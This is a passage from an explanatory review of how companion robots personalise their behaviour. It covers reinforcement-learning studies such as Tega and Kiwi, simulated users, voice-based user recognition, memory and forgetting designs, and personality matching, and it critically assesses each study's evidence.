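| Visitor rated the conversation 6 or 7 out of 7 | Normal speed, detailed (50.0% of conversations) | Normal speed, brief (63.3%) |
| Conversation ended with a goodbye or thanks | Normal speed, brief (30.8%) | Normal speed, brief (39.2%) |
| Conversation lasted at least two exchanges | Slow, brief (42.4%) | Fast, detailed (59.8%) |

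Fast, detailed speech did best at keeping people talking, but it never led to a proper goodbye. Song and colleagues suggest that long answers give people more to ask about and make a clean ending harder. Two companies could therefore start with the same robot and end up with opposite speaking styles if one wanted engagement and the other wanted visitors to get their directions and go. The evidence against the fast, detailed style is weak, though, because the robot tried it only eight times under the goodbye reward. A style that worked a third of the time would still fail eight times in a row about 4% of the time, and a bandit algorithm rarely retries an option it has dropped.

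Smaller decisions about the reward matter too. Mall visitors rate robots generously, so counting a 5 as a success would have made most conversations successful and given the robot little basis for distinguishing the styles. To score goodbyes and exchanges, three of the researchers watched each conversation by video and voted, but home robots will not have such observers. The researchers also ran the robot with randomly chosen styles, but mostly on holidays, when the crowd was different, and they judged a fair comparison difficult. The study therefore shows that the reward changed what the robot learned, but it gives much weaker evidence that learning worked better than choosing a style at random.

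### When one choice affects the next

A bandit treats each choice as separate, but an owner who has just sat through a difficult quiz is in a different mood for whatever comes next. Full reinforcement learning includes these effects by describing the situation as a state, which the robot's actions can change. In Q-learning, a common version, the robot keeps a table with a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every state *s* and action *a*. The number estimates all the reward that will follow from taking that action in that state. After each action, the robot revises it:

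new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × (best *Q* in the next state) − old *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward the robot has just received, α sets how far one experience can shift the estimate, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the old estimate is 20, the reward is 10, the best value in the next state is 40 and γ is 0.9. The target value is then 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46, and with α at 0.125 the estimate rises from 20 to 23.25. An action that brings little immediate reward can therefore have a high value because of what it leads to. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward would count, as in a contextual bandit.

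Park, Grover and colleagues, in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (2019), used Q-learning in Tega, a furry-looking storytelling robot. The study included 67 children aged 4 to 6, all bilingual or learning English, at three schools around Boston. One group had a personalised robot, another had a robot with a fixed curriculum, and a third had no robot. Children with a robot saw it once a week for six to eight sessions. It told a story from a library of 81 picture books, asked questions along the way, and then invited the child to retell the story.

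Each sentence the robot read was an action of one of six types, defined by whether it contained a word new to the child and whether its grammar was below, near or above her level. The robot distinguished 20 states, based on whether and how she answered its questions and how lively her face was compared with her own usual range. The reward was the average of an engagement score and a learning score. If she answered a question with a fairly lively face (the third of four levels), the engagement score was 75. If her retelling then included a phrase with a new word in simple grammar, the learning score was 50, making the reward 62.5. Rewarding learning alone might have taught the robot always to choose the hardest book, and including engagement discouraged this.

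The children took a picture test on 25 target words that the researchers had added to the stories. Guessing would give an error rate of 75%, and all three groups started at about that level. Afterwards, the error rate was 75% without a robot, 61% with the fixed curriculum and 51% with the personalised robot. The difference between the two robot groups was statistically significant, at about two and a half words out of 25. This is some of the better evidence that a robot's learning helps, because both groups had the same machine with the same friendly manner and only the choice of stories differed.

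It is less clear that the gain came from trial and error. The robot's table had 120 entries, and each child produced only about 423 experiences to fill it, fewer than four per entry. Park and colleagues report that the policies had not settled after eight sessions. As evidence of personalisation, they note that any two children's policies agreed on the best action only 21% of the time. But with six actions to choose from, two random policies would agree about 17% of the time. The robot also updated its record of each child's vocabulary and grammar after every retelling, and used that record to work out how hard each book would be for her. A simple rule that matched books to this record might have done just as well, but testing that would have required a fourth group.

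Children with the personalised robot also leaned forward more during the stories and had higher electrodermal activity, a measure of sweat on the skin that tends to rise with excitement. However, their electrodermal activity was already higher during the greeting, which was the same for both groups. These children may have come to expect better stories, or they may have been more excitable to begin with.

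### A month at home with Kiwi

In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism*, Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) used the method in family homes. Seventeen autistic children aged 3 to 7 had a tabletop robot called Kiwi for an average of 41 days. Kiwi played a space explorer who needed help getting home, and the child helped by solving maths puzzles on a tablet.

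The software had five controllers, each for one kind of speech, and a meta-controller that switched them on one at a time. At the start of a session, the disclosure controller had Kiwi admit that it needed help to reach a planet, and the promise controller had it promise to get there if the child finished the day's games. The instruction controller set the puzzles, the feedback controller gave hints after mistakes, and the inquiry controller closed the session with questions about the child's day. Only the instruction and feedback controllers learned from the child. The instruction controller chose among five levels of difficulty for each of ten games, and the feedback controller chose among four levels of help, from restating the goal to almost giving the answer.

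For difficulty, the robot's reward was the level itself if the child made no more than five mistakes, and minus the level if she made more. Success at level 4 earned the robot 4 points, and failure lost it 4. Whether she enjoyed the game did not affect this reward. A child who always succeeds at level 3 earns the robot 3 points a game. If she succeeds at level 5 with probability *p*, she earns it 10*p* − 5 points on average, which is more than 3 only when *p* is above 0.8. The robot should therefore move her from level 3 to level 5 only once she can succeed there more than 80% of the time.

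Clabaugh and colleagues used Q-learning, but the robot picked the next game at random, regardless of the level it had just set. The level therefore had no effect on the next state, so the problem was effectively a contextual bandit with 50 combinations of game and level. Even with this simpler problem, the difficulty began to settle only after more than 100 games, or about ten sessions at the usual 13 games each. The average child had 14 sessions. The help setting settled faster, after 25 to 50 mistakes and requests for help.

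The children's maths scores rose by about 7 points on each of two parts of a standard achievement test, a medium-sized effect, and every child who took the final test improved. But the study had no control group. The researchers explain that autistic children differ so widely that studies usually compare each child's own results before and after. All the children were also in full-time schooling and therapy during that month, and had seen the test before. The researchers report that children improved whether or not the robot had managed to adapt to them, which makes it hard to credit the adaptation for their gains.

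The seven children with usable recordings were engaged 65% of the time on average, with no decline over the month. Those best suited to a low difficulty level were markedly less engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues suspect that while the robot was still learning, it gave these children, who found maths hardest, many games that were too difficult for them.

### Why people make poor practice grounds

A robot learning by trial and error how far to stand from a person must sometimes stand too close, and it can only find this out by making the person uncomfortable. Mistakes matter less when an Aibo is learning to walk, because it can fall over for three hours without bothering anyone.

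It also needs a lot of evidence, because people's reactions vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the robot. In the invented example, suppose rewards for the same behaviour typically vary by 15 points between conversations (a standard deviation of 15). The 24-point gap between near and far was based on two conversations at each distance. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 11% of the time. To detect a real difference of 5 points, with a gap twice its standard error, the robot would need 72 conversations at each distance. With three distances and six conversations a day, that takes 36 days. The robot can move before it is certain, since later rounds can correct a wrong step, but its owner has to put up with the wrong distance until they do.

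She may also have changed by the end of those 36 days. Kubota and Riek (2021) warn in *Methods for Robot Behavior Adaptation for Cognitive Neurorehabilitation* that the preferences, abilities and moods of people with dementia can change quickly, even during a course of training. Huang and colleagues also object that a robot that learns from immediate reactions can miss slower ones. For example, she may laugh at a joke today even if she is growing tired of jokes.

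Designers can reduce the burden of trial and error by giving the robot less to learn. Before using Sota in the mall, Song and colleagues tried all six speaking styles on themselves and kept only those they agreed were natural and safe, so even the worst style the robot could try would be tolerable. Park and colleagues suggest applying what the robot learns in one state to similar states, so that experience with a fairly lively child also informs its estimates for a very lively one. A robot can also start with other people's data. Kiwi's designers used an earlier study of 31 preschoolers to predict how children would perform, though those children were not autistic, and Kiwi still needed its hundred games.

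### Practising on simulated people

In much recent work, the robot practises without the user. Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*, wanted a humanoid robot to decide how many repetitions of an arm exercise to ask of a patient. They could not let an untrained robot experiment on injured people, so they recruited 33 people from rehabilitation care, nearly all physiotherapists or occupational therapists, to play the patients. Each acted out an assigned level of ability and reacted as a real patient might when the robot asked for too much, too little or about the right amount.

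The researchers used these 63 sessions to build a simulated patient with one of three levels of tolerance for effort and one of six kinds of day, such as a good day or a slow decline. The robot then practised on it for about 5,555 sessions, which would take a real patient 15 years at one session a day. The trained policy adjusted sensibly to most simulated patients. On a bad day, it at first asked for too many repetitions but cut back by the third of 18 sets.

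Averaged over a session, the robot usually still asked for slightly more than the patient could do, by up to about one repetition in the results given. The reward probably explains this. Four-fifths of it depended on what share of the repetitions she was capable of the patient completed. Asking for too few always reduced that part, but asking for too many didn't, because the simulated patient stopped at her limit. Asking for too many affected only the remaining fifth, which was based on how hard she said the exercise felt. That part would also be noisy in a real clinic, because the robot used a language model to turn spoken answers into scores. On the sample that a physiotherapist also scored, the two agreed exactly 48% of the time and within one point 94% of the time. Bettosi and colleagues have yet to report a test on real patients, and their policy starts every session with no memory of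 the last.

Language models can also simulate the user, which costs less than hiring clinicians. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 overview of such training, describes UserRL, a system in which a mid-sized model was trained with simulated users and then outperformed larger companies' models. Tests with real people confirmed the result.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) also cautions that real users are often vague, while the simulated users in this kind of training tend to cooperate.

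Other papers discuss further differences between simulated and real people. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a paper on apps for changing health habits, warns that generated answers may vary less than real people's and may represent poorer people and racial minorities less well. It proposes using generated answers to find promising versions of an algorithm, which researchers would then check against real behaviour. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) notes that simulated behaviour differs systematically from human behaviour, and tries to reduce the difference by training the simulator on written criticism from a second model.

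A robot that practises with simulated users who are too easy to please will learn behaviour that fails with its owner. *MIMESIS* (2026) found that off-the-shelf language models substantially distort how difficult an interaction is when they play the user. The paper presents a simulator trained on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Software agents that practised with this simulator did better with nine unfamiliar kinds of simulated user than agents that practised with GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model. The result doesn't establish how the agents would do with people, since the test users were also models. The simulator also produces only conversation, while a companion robot has to learn how its owner reacts to its movements, such as when it approaches her chair.

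## Recognising and remembering a person

Many companion robots share a home with more than one person, and a robot can learn what each person likes only if it can identify whose reactions it is recording. Suppose a wife picks the quiet greeting nine times out of ten, and her husband picks the loud one just as often. If the robot keeps a single user model for both and records equally many choices from each, it will estimate that neither has a preference, and more data will increase its confidence in that error.

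### Telling people apart

To recognise someone, a robot finds the stored person who resembles them most and then checks whether the resemblance is close enough. Without this check, it would mistake every visitor for someone it knows. A neural network turns a picture of a face or a recording of a voice into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two samples of the same person. A common way to compare embeddings is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

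Most robots that recognise their users do it by face. Mía, a robot rabbit from the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid (UC3M), has no camera and recognises people by voice. According to UC3M's *Robotic pet rabbit created that recognizes who hugs it by their voice* (2026), the university is testing Mía with older people with cognitive decline at day centres in Madrid, and the voiceprints never leave the robot.

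*A User Recognition Methodology Based on Voice Biometrics and Dynamic Clustering* (Segura-Bencomo, Maroto-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the rabbit recognises people by voice. When someone speaks, the rabbit converts the recording into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. A clustering algorithm then checks whether the embedding is close enough to an existing group to belong to it. If it is, the rabbit has identified the user, whom it labels with a random code because it never needs to say a name. If it isn't, the rabbit sets the sample aside. Once three such samples fall into the same new group, the rabbit creates a profile. If they fall into different groups, perhaps because two visitors took turns speaking, it discards them and starts again.

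This method matched 91.3% of recorded samples from 40 volunteers to the right person. The researchers then had ten people aged 21 to 39 each read aloud to the rabbit for three or four minutes.

| | Five people it knew | Five strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Voice samples | 116 | 107 |
| Correct | 85 (73%) | 76 (71%) |
| Matched to someone else | 1 | 0 |
| Matched to nobody | 14 | 24 |
| Matched to a second profile of the same person | 16 | 7 |

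Segura-Bencomo and colleagues give an overall failure rate of 0.45%, which counts only the one sample that the rabbit matched to someone else. It leaves out 23 samples from two people, each of whom the rabbit registered as two different users. The second profile is empty, so the robot has to start personalising again for someone it may have known for weeks. The researchers suggest forgetting codes that the rabbit has not heard for some time, which would tidy the database but also discard whatever the robot had learned under the old code. The rabbit also sometimes put two people in one group when it loaded its database, and the test still counted a later match to that group as correct.

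Samples that match nobody do less harm, since the rabbit assumes that the last person it recognised is still there. But it therefore treats anyone who hugs it without speaking as the previous speaker. It also ignores remarks of fewer than ten words, so it could not learn who lives in a home from the first "good morning", as UC3M hopes robots will. The test speakers were young adults reading one at a time, while the rabbit's intended users are older and, in a day centre, likely to talk over one another. The designers have not yet made the rabbit behave differently with each person it identifies.

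### Events, facts and the current conversation

Once a robot has identified the speaker, it can look up what it has stored about them. *M2HRI* divides a robot's memory into three parts, using terms from psychology. Working memory holds the latest turns of the current conversation and empties before the next session. Semantic memory holds facts, such as the name of the owner's daughter. Episodic memory holds events with their time and circumstances, such as the owner cutting her exercises short on Tuesday because her knee hurt.

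If a user says "it's better today" a minute after mentioning her knee, the robot can work out what "it" means from working memory. If she last mentioned the knee on Tuesday, the robot needs an episodic memory of that conversation. Knowing only that she has a bad knee would help the robot guess what "it" means, but the robot couldn't use that fact to compare today with Tuesday.

The boundary between facts and events is blurry. *M2HRI* puts a user's preferences in episodic memory, although "likes tea" looks like a fact. Robots often infer such facts from events. For example, a robot might conclude from five cups of tea that someone likes tea. If it keeps only the conclusion, it cannot later check whether the cups were all for visitors.

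Around 2010, researchers at the University of Hertfordshire built semantic and episodic memory into a companion for their Robot House, a home they use for experiments. The companion remembered a user's preferences for daily tasks, and the user's input gradually changed its behaviour. In *Managing social constraints on recharge behaviour for robot companions using memory* (2011), Deshmukh, Lim and colleagues had a robot record when people in a workplace arrived, left and took breaks. It learned their usual pattern from these events and recharged when they were least likely to need it. A later Hertfordshire project, *What has happened today?* (2015), showed users the robot's record of events, which they found useful for remembering their own routines.

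*Forgetting Through Generalisation* (Lim, Enz and colleagues, 2011) describes a related companion that stored each event as a record with fields for the subject, action, object, time and place. Robots built on language models can store ordinary sentences and find them by meaning. Their designers don't have to predict which details will matter, but the robot may end up storing almost anything that people say near it.

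### One remark through HARMONI

*HARMONI* (Malécot, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) presents such a memory, designed for nursing homes, where several residents may share a room. In one example, a robot is reminding one resident of an appointment when a second resident interrupts to ask about her own. If the second resident then asks, "Where is the appointment?", the robot has to answer about hers. HARMONI handles such a question in five steps.

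1. Software detects speech, finds the faces in the video and uses lip movements to pick out the speaker.
2. It turns her face into an embedding and looks for a match among the stored users, creating a new profile if it finds none. Another model transcribes what she said.
3. It compares the meaning of her question with her profile and past conversations, and retrieves the relevant entries. It also loads the short-term record of who is present and what they have just said.
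4. A language model writes the reply from all of this, with safeguards meant to keep sensitive information out of it.
5. In parallel, a second call to the language model looks for new facts in her remark and updates her profile, which appears on a screen.

The system also estimates her age, gender and emotion from her face and voice, and stores these guesses in the profile alongside the things she said.

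The paper's abstract refers to four datasets, but the text describes three and a trial with older people. The first dataset has 45 videos of six people, with up to four people in each video. HARMONI identified the right speaker 89.6% of the time and the right profile 97.9% of the time. If errors in the two steps are independent, both steps succeed about 88% of the time. In a nursing home, the system would have to distinguish many more than six people.

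The second dataset, LoCoMo, contains long conversations with notes on what the speakers reveal about themselves. Malécot and colleagues measured how often each language model extracted nothing from a turn that contained something worth noting.

| Model | Turns missed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 77% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91% |

The largest of the four open models did worst, so size evidently did not predict performance. HARMONI normally runs on Gemma 3 27B, which missed about one turn in four. The researchers also tested whether one call to GPT-4o could both write the reply and update the profile. A second language model scored the resulting profiles against the correct ones, giving 5.7 to 6.8 out of 10 for the single call and 7.9 to 8.4 for separate calls.

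The third dataset, PersonaFeedback, pairs questions with user profiles. On specific questions, all six models tested gave better answers when HARMONI selected the relevant profile entries than when they received the whole profile or none of it. On general questions, the smaller models did better with the whole profile. A language model again judged the answers.

In the nursing-home trial, 20 people aged 65 to 91 used the system for 15 minutes each. They rated its usability at 82.4 on a standard questionnaire where anything above 72 is acceptable, and two experts on ageing gave it about 4 out of 5. The system remembered most of what people told it, but it could not retain exact appointment times and often replaced them with words like "soon". For someone who depends on reminders, the time is the most important detail. Because each person used the system for only 15 minutes, the trial could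 not show whether its memory still works after a month.

### What being remembered does for people

*M2HRI* compared robots with and without long-term memory using ratings from 15 people, who watched videos of a user telling two small humanoid robots her preferences. On a five-point scale, long-term memory raised ratings by about 2.5 points for recall and 2.7 for awareness of her preferences, but by only 1 for naturalness. The first two gains were almost inevitable, because robots without long-term memory had little to recall.

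In *Not Forgotten*, Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) asked participants, mostly students, for their name and five other details, such as a comfort food, a hobby and a dream destination. They entered the answers into the memory of Kim, a humanoid robot head. A week later, 43 of the participants watched two videos of Kim responding to the same six prompts. In one video Kim suggested ordering pizza, while in the other it used the viewer's own answers and might suggest ramen to someone who had named it as a comfort meal.

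With memory, Kim's ratings out of 7 rose from 3.77 to 4.40 for sociability, from 3.21 to 4.09 for trustworthiness, and from 3.07 to 3.91 for warmth. The researchers had worried that precise recall might seem intrusive, but the rating for how disturbing Kim seemed barely changed, from 4.22 to 4.23. Both figures are slightly above the middle of the scale, so viewers found the head somewhat disturbing with or without memory. Overall, 27 viewers preferred the version with memory and 16 the one without, a difference that could be due to chance.

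Aschenbrenner and colleagues call Kim's memory episodic, but they acknowledge that the questionnaire preferences it held are closer to a semantic profile. Viewers had supplied these harmless details on purpose, and they might react differently to a robot that mentions something it learned in passing.

Neither experiment involved an actual conversation between a participant and a robot. *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship* (Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks, 2022) provides better evidence in this respect. In that study, 46 Dutch schoolchildren, nearly all aged 8 to 10, talked to a robot called Hero in five 15-minute sessions over two months. All the children followed a continuing story about Hero's part in the Robot Olympics.

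With 24 of the 46 children, the robot Hero used its memory about once a minute from the second session on. It called each child by name, mentioned things the child had told it, referred to earlier topics and remembered the child's choices in the story. It chose subjects to match the child's interests, explained why it was raising them and promised others for next time. It also greeted the child with a secret handshake they had made up together. The other 22 children got a wave, random topics and generic lines of the same length.

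After the last session, the children with the personalised robot were more willing to continue than the other group (median 4.8 out of 5 against 4.3). They also felt closer to the robot (3.95 against 3.41), though closeness had fallen in both groups. Neither measure differed significantly in earlier comparisons, and the difference in how the two groups' willingness changed over the five sessions narrowly missed significance. The results are consistent with the idea that memory matters once the novelty effect fades, but the groups differed significantly only after the last session.

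Children smiled more when the robot used its memory. The secret handshake made 44% of them smile, compared with 14% for the wave. Some of this difference may be because a dance move is more fun than a wave. References to what a child had said are a fairer test, because the other group heard a generic line at the same point. The references made 36% of children smile, compared with 6% for the generic line.

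Memory did not lead the children to tell the robot more about themselves. Ligthart and colleagues suspect that their prompts, such as asking why chilli pepper was a child's favourite topping, invited only short factual answers. Adults talking about their health may respond differently. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites research on CareCall, a system for public-health check-ins, in which long-term memory encouraged people to share more about their health.

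### Forgetting as a design choice

A robot could keep everything it records until it runs out of storage, so its designers have to decide whether and how it forgets. In *How personality and memory of a robot can influence user modeling* (2024), Matcovich, Gena and Vernero propose giving robots different memories to match their personalities. Each kind of information gets a probability of recall, and the robot treats anything below 0.7 as forgotten. Their cheerful SunnyBot would remember a user's name (0.8) but not her profession (0.4). It would only simulate forgetting, keeping the profession in storage but not using it.

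Generalisation replaces many events with a pattern. The companion that Lim and colleagues built in 2011 looked for details that occurred together in at least four events. It first counted single details, such as "subject: Amy", then combined the frequent ones into pairs, triples and so on up to six, dropping any combination that was too rare. In their example, the companion offers Amy fruit to learn which kinds she likes. One pattern it extracts, from five events, is that talking to Amy is desirable. Such patterns save space and could guide later behaviour, but this one does not record whether Amy likes bananas. The four-event minimum would also exclude a one-off event such as a fall.

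The same researchers asked 64 people to imagine living with a robot for six months. The participants preferred a robot with human-like forgetting to one with a permanent memory, even if the permanent memory could be reset. In a second study, 20 people watched videos of an on-screen companion. Significantly more of them found its conversation natural when it remembered only important events, but slightly more liked the version that remembered everything. People may find perfect recall unnatural but still want it in a machine that reminds them to take their medication.

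Kim's memory uses gradual decay. When choosing what to recall, it scores each memory as follows:

score = 50 × similarity + strength

strength = (3 × freshness + 2 × ln(1 + *n*) + 1.5 × recency) × emotion

Similarity is the cosine similarity between the memory and what the user has just said. Freshness falls from 1 to 0 over the 10 days after the robot stores the memory, and recency does the same over the 20 days after the robot last used it. The variable *n* is the number of times the robot has retrieved the memory. Emotion ranges from 1 for a neutral memory to about 1.7 for the most intense. A memory at zero strength can still return if it closely matches the conversation, so the robot never fully forgets anything. Aschenbrenner and colleagues have not yet tested this decay with users over time.

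### Hard cases

Decay does not reliably remove **outdated facts**. Suppose Kim's owner has had coffee at breakfast for months, and the robot has retrieved this fact ten times, most recently yesterday. This morning she said that her doctor had told her to give up coffee. If both memories are neutral, the old one has a strength of 2 × ln 11 + 1.5 × 0.95, or about 6.2, and the new one has 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. The old fact ranks first unless the new one's similarity to the current conversation is higher by at least about 0.03. Each further retrieval strengthens the old fact. The language model may receive both memories and detect the contradiction, especially if they are dated.

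*M2HRI* adds new memories to the old ones and filters out redundant entries, but that filter wouldn't remove an old fact that a new one contradicts. HARMONI rewrites the profile after each remark, so it can replace the old fact, but a joke about never touching coffee again could also replace a fact that is still true. Keeping both entries, with dates and a note of which one currently applies, would avoid both errors. An entry can also expire without anyone contradicting it, as "appointment soon" does once the appointment has passed. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) presents Memora, a test of whether software agents can combine information from many sessions without relying on memories that are no longer valid.

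**False memories** can arise from mistakes, such as HARMONI picking the wrong speaker and recording a husband's dislike of the neighbours in his wife's profile. Matcovich and colleagues propose creating some deliberately. Their anxious robot, MindStorm, stores a neutral expression as a negative one, while SunnyBot stores it as positive. A robot like MindStorm might ask its owner why she was upset yesterday when she wasn't, and someone with dementia may be unable to contradict it. A robot has some way of checking a memory if it keeps the original words with their time and speaker, rather than only a summary such as "dislikes neighbours".

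The robot may also hear **remarks meant for someone else**. For example, a daughter visiting her mother might say, "You really must stop eating biscuits." HARMONI's first two steps would identify the daughter as the speaker and open her profile, but none of its steps identifies the person she is speaking to. It might therefore search the remark for a fact about the daughter, although it was advice for her mother. The robots in *M2HRI* estimate where a person is looking, which could help, though people often look away from the person they are talking to.

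A robot may also repeat a remark to the wrong person. If a husband tells the robot about a surprise party and later sits in the same room as his wife, HARMONI may load memories about both of them before it answers her. It relies on its safeguards to avoid revealing the party to her, and the tests did not measure how well those safeguards work. Lim, Aylett and colleagues (2009), in *A Socially-Aware Memory for Companion Agents*, had already proposed "situational forgetting", in which a companion keeps sensitive information but does not disclose it when doing so would breach the user's privacy.

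That would not satisfy an owner who wants the robot to forget something altogether. Suppose she regrets telling it about a quarrel with her sister. Kim's formula makes an emotional memory stronger than a neutral one of the same age, whether the emotion is grief or joy. *An Initial Memory Model for Virtual and Robot Companions* (2009), from the Hertfordshire group, proposes that a companion forget sensitive events by generalising them. But the robot would then still remember something like "often argues with her sister", which may be what she wants it to forget.

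Deletion comes closest to what she wants, and she may have a legal right to it, but the robot has to find everything it derived from the conversation. It may have written a summary of the evening, or lowered its estimate of how much she enjoys talking about family. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether memories leak into unrelated subjects or encourage flattery, describes how many chatbots insert every stored memory into each new conversation. If the robot works this way, one surviving sentence about the quarrel could affect its answer when she asks whom to invite for her birthday.

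## Matching the robot's manner to the user's personality

In personality matching, a robot chooses its interaction style according to the user's measured or inferred personality. A companion robot can infer personality from months of remembered conversation. For example, it may have learned separately that its owner ignores loud greetings, answers briefly and sits well back from it. If it infers that she is an introvert, it can become quieter, slower and more distant all at once, even in situations where it has never seen her react.

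A personality trait is a tendency to think, feel and behave in similar ways across situations and over time. Most researchers use the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, whose opposite is emotional stability. *Towards engagement models that consider individual factors in HRI* (Ivaldi, Lefort and colleagues, 2015) describes traits as almost invariant in adults. This stability appeals to designers because a trait should still apply years after the robot measured it, even though a style that suits the user one day may annoy her the next.

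Most of the work on matching concerns extraversion, the tendency to be sociable, talkative and assertive. *A Review of Personality in Human-Robot Interactions* (Robert, Alahmad and colleagues, 2020) found 15 papers on matching, 12 of which measured extraversion.

### How a robot acts extraverted

Designers give robots the cues that people use to recognise extraverts and introverts. The table combines cues from the review by Robert and colleagues with cues from *Socially Assistive Robots* (Tapus and Matarić, 2007). The distances come from an experiment described in *Influence of User Personality Traits and Attitudes on Interactions With Social Robots* (Kabacińska, Dosso and colleagues, 2025).

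| Cue | Extraverted robot | Introverted robot |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Louder | Quieter |
| Pitch | Higher | Lower |
| Speed of speech | Faster | Slower |
| Distance | 0.6 m | 0.8 m |
| Gestures | Frequent | Sparing |
| Gaze at the person | Long and frequent | Brief and rare |
| Wording | "You can do more than that!" | "I'm here for you." |

People do not always notice these differences, which Robert and colleagues suggest is one reason some experiments on matching find no effect. The cues also have uses unrelated to personality, so an owner who turns up the volume may be an extravert or may be hard of hearing.

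### Like or unlike

The similarity hypothesis holds that people prefer a robot whose personality resembles their own. It comes from research on friendship and attraction between people, and researchers applied it first to computers and then to robots. In 2001 Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee found that extraverts preferred an extraverted computer voice. According to the complementarity hypothesis, people prefer a robot that differs from them, much as a talkative person may want a good listener.

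The two hypotheses imply opposite designs for the same owner, but both assume that the owner's personality matters. It is also possible that nearly everyone likes the same sort of robot, in which case the designer could skip the personality test.

### Two exercise robots

The best-known evidence for similarity comes from Tapus and Matarić, who also published their work as a journal article in 2008. They wanted a robot that would encourage stroke patients through their exercises without touching them. They recruited 19 people, 12 extraverts and 7 introverts according to the Eysenck Personality Inventory, a standard questionnaire. Participants drew lines on an easel, lifted books to a shelf, moved pencils between bins and turned newspaper pages, tasks similar to those in stroke rehabilitation.

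Every participant exercised with both an extraverted robot and an introverted one. A session ended when the person finished all four exercises or told the robot to stop. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the robot's personality was a lot like theirs.

| | With the extraverted robot | With the introverted robot |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverts, average time | 8.11 minutes | 5.21 minutes |
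| Introverts, average time | 6.10 minutes | 7.41 minutes |
| Extraverts, "a lot like yours" | 4.91 | 3.16 |
| Introverts, "a lot like yours" | 3.57 | 4.57 |

The ratings show that participants recognised the match. They don't show that participants liked it, since a person can find a robot very like herself and wish it weren't. The times are better evidence. Extraverts stayed 2.9 minutes longer with the robot that matched them, and introverts 1.3 minutes longer. These figures fit a simple sum in which a match adds about 2.1 minutes for anybody and an extraverted robot adds a further 0.8 minutes, whoever is exercising. On this reading, matching mattered more than having a lively robot, but liveliness helped too. (The speech recogniser sometimes heard breathing or background noise as "stop" and ended a session early, so the times are rough.)

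A larger problem is that the two robots differed in more than personality. By design, the extraverted one challenged people in a loud, high voice, and the introverted one comforted them in a soft, low voice. Participants noticed the difference, rating the first 5.10 and the second 3.21 on a scale from nurturing to challenging. Extraverts may like extraverted robots, or they may like a coach who pushes them and would have stayed just as long with one who pushed them quietly. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a soft-spoken robot that challenged people and a loud one that comforted them. The distinction matters to designers, who need to know whether a robot should stop challenging an introvert or just lower its voice.

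### Adjusting the manner during the session

Tapus and Matarić then let the robot adjust its own manner, in two studies with 12 participants each. People stood facing the robot and moved pencils from one bin to another for up to 15 minutes. The second bin stood on a scale, which the system used to count the pencils. The robot varied its therapy style, distance and speed of movement through the policy gradient method that Kohl and Stone had used to teach the Aibo to walk.

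The robot's reward was the number of exercises the person had completed in the previous 15 seconds. The robot recalculated this every second and averaged it over 60 seconds to score each policy (a combination of style, distance and speed). If the score fell below 7 exercises, the robot began to change its settings. After ten minutes the threshold dropped to 6, to allow for tiredness. The robot would therefore never have changed its settings for someone who worked fast enough, however much she disliked its manner.

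In the first study, the robot learned which style of encouragement to use. For extraverts, the styles ranged from a coach who shouted "Move! Move!" to milder encouragement. For introverts, they ranged from supportive to nurturing. Tapus and Matarić report that participants tended to prefer the matched robot and did more or longer exercise with it. For the second study, the researchers recorded the same script in the voices of an American man, an American woman, a man with a French accent and a woman with a Romanian accent. In most cases, the robot settled on the voice the participant preferred.

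These results are encouraging for adaptation, but they are weaker evidence about personality than they seem. *Towards Active Learning for Socially Assistive Robots*, a short paper by the same two researchers, describes the robot as changing its personality to raise the number of exercises. That reward does not depend on whether the robot resembles the user. The questionnaire had already determined the range of styles the robot would offer, so an introvert who would work best when shouted at apparently never got to try that style.

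Sessions were also short for this kind of learning. The robot can raise, lower or leave alone each of three settings, which gives 27 combinations around any starting point. Trying each for a minute would take 27 minutes. Although the method can work with a sample of them, Tapus and Matarić accept that finding the best policy may take several sessions. They consider this reasonable because therapists also need several sessions to get to know a patient. But none of their participants was a stroke patient. A healthy person can move pencils for a quarter of an hour without much encouragement, while someone with a weak arm may find the same exercise tiring and discouraging, and may be unable to do more when the robot says "You can do more than that!"

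### A robot dog for its opposite

The leading result for complementarity comes from Kwan Min Lee, who had helped establish the similarity effect for computer voices. In *Can robots manifest personality?*, Lee, Peng and colleagues (2006) gave Sony's robot dog Aibo an extraverted or an introverted manner and had 48 people each interact with one version. Half the participants were extraverts and half introverts, so each pairing of person and dog had about 12 people.

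Participants recognised the robot dog's personality from its actions and sounds. When its personality was the opposite of their own, they enjoyed it more and found it more intelligent and more attractive as company. So people can correctly identify a robot as unlike themselves and prefer it for that reason, which the ratings in the exercise study could not have detected.

Neither experiment is large enough to outweigh the other, and the robots had different jobs. Aibo was there to play with. A shy person may like a robot dog that makes the first move but not want an exercise coach to do the same. Joosse and colleagues tested the effect of the job in 2013, with a robot that worked as either a tour guide or a cleaner. As Robert and colleagues summarise it, extraverts liked an extraverted robot more when it was a tour guide, and introverts liked a robot with the opposite personality when it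 was a cleaner.

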